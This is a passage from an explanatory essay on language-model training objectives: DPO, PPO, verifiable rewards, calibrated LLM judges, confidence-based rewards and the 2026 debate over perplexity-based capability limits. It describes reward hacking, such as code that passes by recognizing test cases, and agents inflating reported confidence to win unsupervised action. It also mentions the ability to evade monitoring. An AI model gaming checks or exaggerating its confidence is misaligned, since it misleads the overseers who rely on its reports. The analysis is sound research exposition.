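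r(y) - β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives it, π₀(y) is its probability before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. They also mixed in some next-token training, because the model otherwise got worse at several standard language tasks.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. The distribution that maximizes the penalized objective is proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the score gives

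r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant,

and the constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. Developers can therefore put this expression into the logistic loss and train the language model on the comparisons directly. The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the other one from 10% to 1%, the loss goes down, even though the model now gives the preferred answer less often.

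None of these objectives rewards accurate probabilities of what people write, and training on them can make the probabilities learned in pretraining less accurate. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that found worse calibration after training on human preferences.

### A different meaning of "surrogate"

Ouyang and colleagues maximized the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO uses a "clipped surrogate objective", but "surrogate" has a different meaning here than it does for hinge loss.

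The problem that PPO addresses is stale data. Generating answers is expensive, so an algorithm takes several steps on the same batch, and after the first step the model is no longer the one that produced the answers. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it, and let A be the advantage, the amount by which the action did better than expected. The average of ρ · A over the old data estimates how much the current model would gain. It has the right slope at the start, when ρ is 1, but it becomes unreliable as the two models drift apart. PPO therefore maximizes the average of

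min(ρA, clip(ρ)A),

where clip(ρ) keeps ρ between, say, 0.8 and 1.2. If an action had an advantage of 1, raising its probability by 20% brings the objective to 1.2, and raising it further brings no more. If a bad action with an advantage of -1 has become 50% more likely, the objective is -1.5 and not -1.2, so the algorithm still has a reason to correct the mistake.

Hinge loss is a good substitute for the error count only if minimizing it leads to few errors. PPO's objective replaces the expected reward because the algorithm has no fresh samples. This objective needs to be accurate only near the current model, and nobody optimizes it to convergence. PPO does not address whether the reward itself is worth maximizing.

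### Maximizing the number of right answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on the code. The language model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is the model's accuracy, so training optimizes the target directly.

Gradient descent can't use an ordinary classifier's error count, but a language model samples its answers at random, so its chance of being right changes smoothly with its parameters. The earlier model, with one parameter w and an input of 2, has a score of -1 at w = -0.5, where the right answer is +1. If it answers +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(-score)) instead of using the score's sign, its chance of being right is 27%, and that chance rises at a rate of 0.39 per unit of w.

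In general, let π(y) be the probability of answer y and R(y) its reward. The chance of a right answer is p, the sum of π(y)R(y) over all answers. The slope of π(y) equals π(y) times the slope of ln π(y), so

slope of p = average over sampled answers of R(y) × (slope of ln π(y)).

An algorithm can estimate the right-hand side by sampling answers and checking them, then use the estimate to make the correct answers more likely. This doesn't require a derivative of the checker.

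The same identity applied to p itself gives

slope of p = p × (slope of ln p).

For any one question, the gradient of expected accuracy therefore points in the same direction as the gradient of the log-likelihood of a correct answer, but it is p times as large, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. When p is 1%, it is a hundredth of the size. Sampling makes this problem worse. GRPO, a common method, draws a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so a group in which every answer fails provides no training signal.

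| Chance of a right answer | Gradient relative to log-likelihood | Chance that 8 samples all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 99.2% |

Training on accuracy thus concentrates on questions that the model can already answer fairly often. Whether this is a fault depends on the user. A series expansion shows what is at stake:

-ln p = (1 - p) + (1 - p)²/2 + (1 - p)³/3 + ...

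The first term, 1 - p, is the chance of failing once, and (1 - p)² is the chance of failing twice. Accuracy counts only the first term, which suits someone who will ask once and use the answer. Log-likelihood also counts failures over many attempts, which matters to a mathematician who can run the model a thousand times and use a proof checker to find a correct proof.

With two possible answers, the chance that a sampled answer is wrong equals the absolute-difference loss from the second view, which, unlike log loss, isn't proper. Training on accuracy therefore favors always giving the more common answer over sampling each answer as often as it is right.

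### Does the plea of intractability still hold?

Cortes and Vapnik gave up minimizing the number of errors because that problem is NP-complete. Sampling doesn't remove that obstacle. The expected accuracy of a halfspace with randomized answers of this kind is the average accuracy of ordinary halfspaces with different thresholds, so at least one of those is at least as accurate. Any fast method that always found a good randomized halfspace could therefore be used to find a good ordinary one quickly. The theorem of Feldman and colleagues rules this out unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

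Developers train deep networks with cross-entropy even though it doesn't guarantee the best solution, so the lack of such a guarantee no longer rules out training on the target directly. The practical obstacle is that an untrained model would almost never receive a reward. If it chose among 32,000 tokens at random, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. Pretraining makes correct answers common enough for sampling to find them. For tasks with a reliable checker, intractability is therefore a good reason to start with a surrogate, but not to avoid training on the target afterward.

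The outcome then depends on the checker. Agnihotri and Kapoor observe that exact checkers exist for final answers in mathematics and for tests of code, but not for proofs, partly correct work, open-ended answers or most of what people mean by alignment. Even an exact checker evaluates only part of the result. A student who asks for a solution wants correct reasoning as well as the correct number, but a checker that compares only the number gives full marks to wrong reasoning that happens to reach it. A program can pass its tests by recognizing the test cases. Giving a reward of 0 to both wrong answers and admissions of ignorance encourages guessing, as it does in benchmarks.

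Using a language model as the judge widens the range of tasks but brings back a fallible reward model. Such judges tend to be overconfident, Agnihotri and Kapoor write, and their verdicts can depend on the order of the options or on a single token. They tried to repair this by calibration. Their judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters, gives a probability that an answer is correct, and they adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labeled answers from other models. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 5,584 mathematics problems and changed only the reward:

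| Reward | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| No further training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Calibrated judge, without the reference answers | 76.8% |
| Checker with the reference answers | 76.9% |

The random reward is a useful control, because other researchers have seen Qwen models improve under random rewards. Here it made almost no difference, so the judge's verdicts must account for most of the gain.

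On 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge did less well. It gave the answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. Training with the judge led to 74.1% accuracy on the test, compared with 75.3% with the checker. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tried giving failed answers partial credit for the share of steps before the first error, so that a group of eight failures would still provide a gradient. Adding this to the checker gave 75.7%. Testing the same model twice produced figures almost a point apart, so none of these differences in accuracy is reliable. Both researchers work at the company that made the judge, which is about fifteen times the size of the model it graded. Using a judge no stronger than the model it grades would be a harder test, and developers of the most capable models face that situation.

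### Rewarding honest confidence

A right-or-wrong reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the model was sure or guessing. Damani and colleagues addressed this by subtracting the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from the reward, as described earlier. In their experiments, training with the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the calibration error was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the combined one.

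In that reward, the stated confidence affects only the Brier score. Lovén and colleagues study what happens when stating higher confidence also brings other benefits. Suppose an agent may act without supervision only if it reports at least an 80% chance of success, and its reward includes a bonus for acting. For a task with a 60% chance of success, reporting 80% worsens the expected Brier score by (0.8 - 0.6)² = 0.04. If the bonus is larger than that, training rewards the agent for exaggerating.

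A gradual rule doesn't cure the problem. If the chance of approval equals the reported confidence r, the expected reward, apart from a constant, is

-(r - p)² + b · r,

where b is the value of approval. This is highest at r = p + b/2, so a bonus of 0.1 leads to reports that are 5 percentage points too high. Lovén and colleagues prove that any approval rule that depends on the report destroys strict propriety, and that detecting an inflation of size Δ takes a number of cases proportional to at least 1/Δ². For 5 points that is on the order of hundreds.

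They tested the predictions in 540 configurations by sampling several outputs from a language model and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. All five hypotheses held, and they held again for two other families of models. Picking the best of several samples shows which outputs the reward favors, but it isn't the same as training a model on that reward. The result matters for the second view, which relies on users being able to act on reported probabilities, because a proper scoring rule is no longer enough to encourage honest reports when the reporter has a stake in what users do.

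An agent's chance of success changes as it works through a long task, which raises a further difficulty. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) scores the probability the agent reports at each step, then takes a weighted average of the scores. If the weights are fixed and positive and each step's score is strictly proper, the agent gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability throughout. Common alternatives combine the reports into one number before scoring them. For example, an agent that reports 10%, 50% and 90% before succeeding has the same average as one that reports 50% at every step and succeeds, so a Brier score of the average can't distinguish them. A person deciding when to step in would want to know the difference. Raghu and colleagues propose their score for evaluating agents, and training on it would need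 care for the reason Lovén and colleagues give.

### Perplexity as a yardstick of capability

In late 2026, the pretraining loss became a proposed basis for limits on AI development. On November 22, Pachocki proposed using perplexity, "or, equivalently, cross-entropy loss", to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They want laboratories to agree on successive limits and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They didn't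 say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

The proposal treats a low loss as a sign that a model is powerful, and power as a reason for caution. This differs from treating the loss as a statement of what people want, since nobody would then need to limit how well a model does on it.

OpenAI also published the figures for 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the average log loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that, according to OpenAI, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results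 in mathematics. So models with lower loss do seem to be more capable.

It also misses a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems, write code and be helpful. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the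 post, gives the figures that Kaplan used:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, and attributes much of the 22-point difference between them to reinforcement learning.

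Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a cap would not prevent. Among downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap had pushed developers to put all their effort into other methods.

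Kaplan's second objection, as 凤凰网科技 reports it, is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, states 80% confidence in its choice and is right 80% of the time. Its average log loss is 0.50. Raising the stated confidence to 99% increases the loss to 0.93, though every choice stays the same and a simple adjustment could later restore the original probabilities. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports the related result that perplexity favors a more confident model only if it is sufficiently more accurate. In this example, a model with 99% confidence would need to be right more than 89% of the time to have a lower loss than the first model. One that was right 85% of the time would have a higher loss, despite making fewer mistakes. That ranking suits someone who wants accurate probabilities,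 but it is a poor measure of what a model can do.

Comparing losses between companies is even harder because, as Mowshowitz points out, their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models give a passage the same probability, e^(-100), but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25.

Kaplan's last objection is that, under a cap, companies that could no longer lower their pretraining loss would put more into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track the loss together with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring,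 and how much AI is speeding up AI research.
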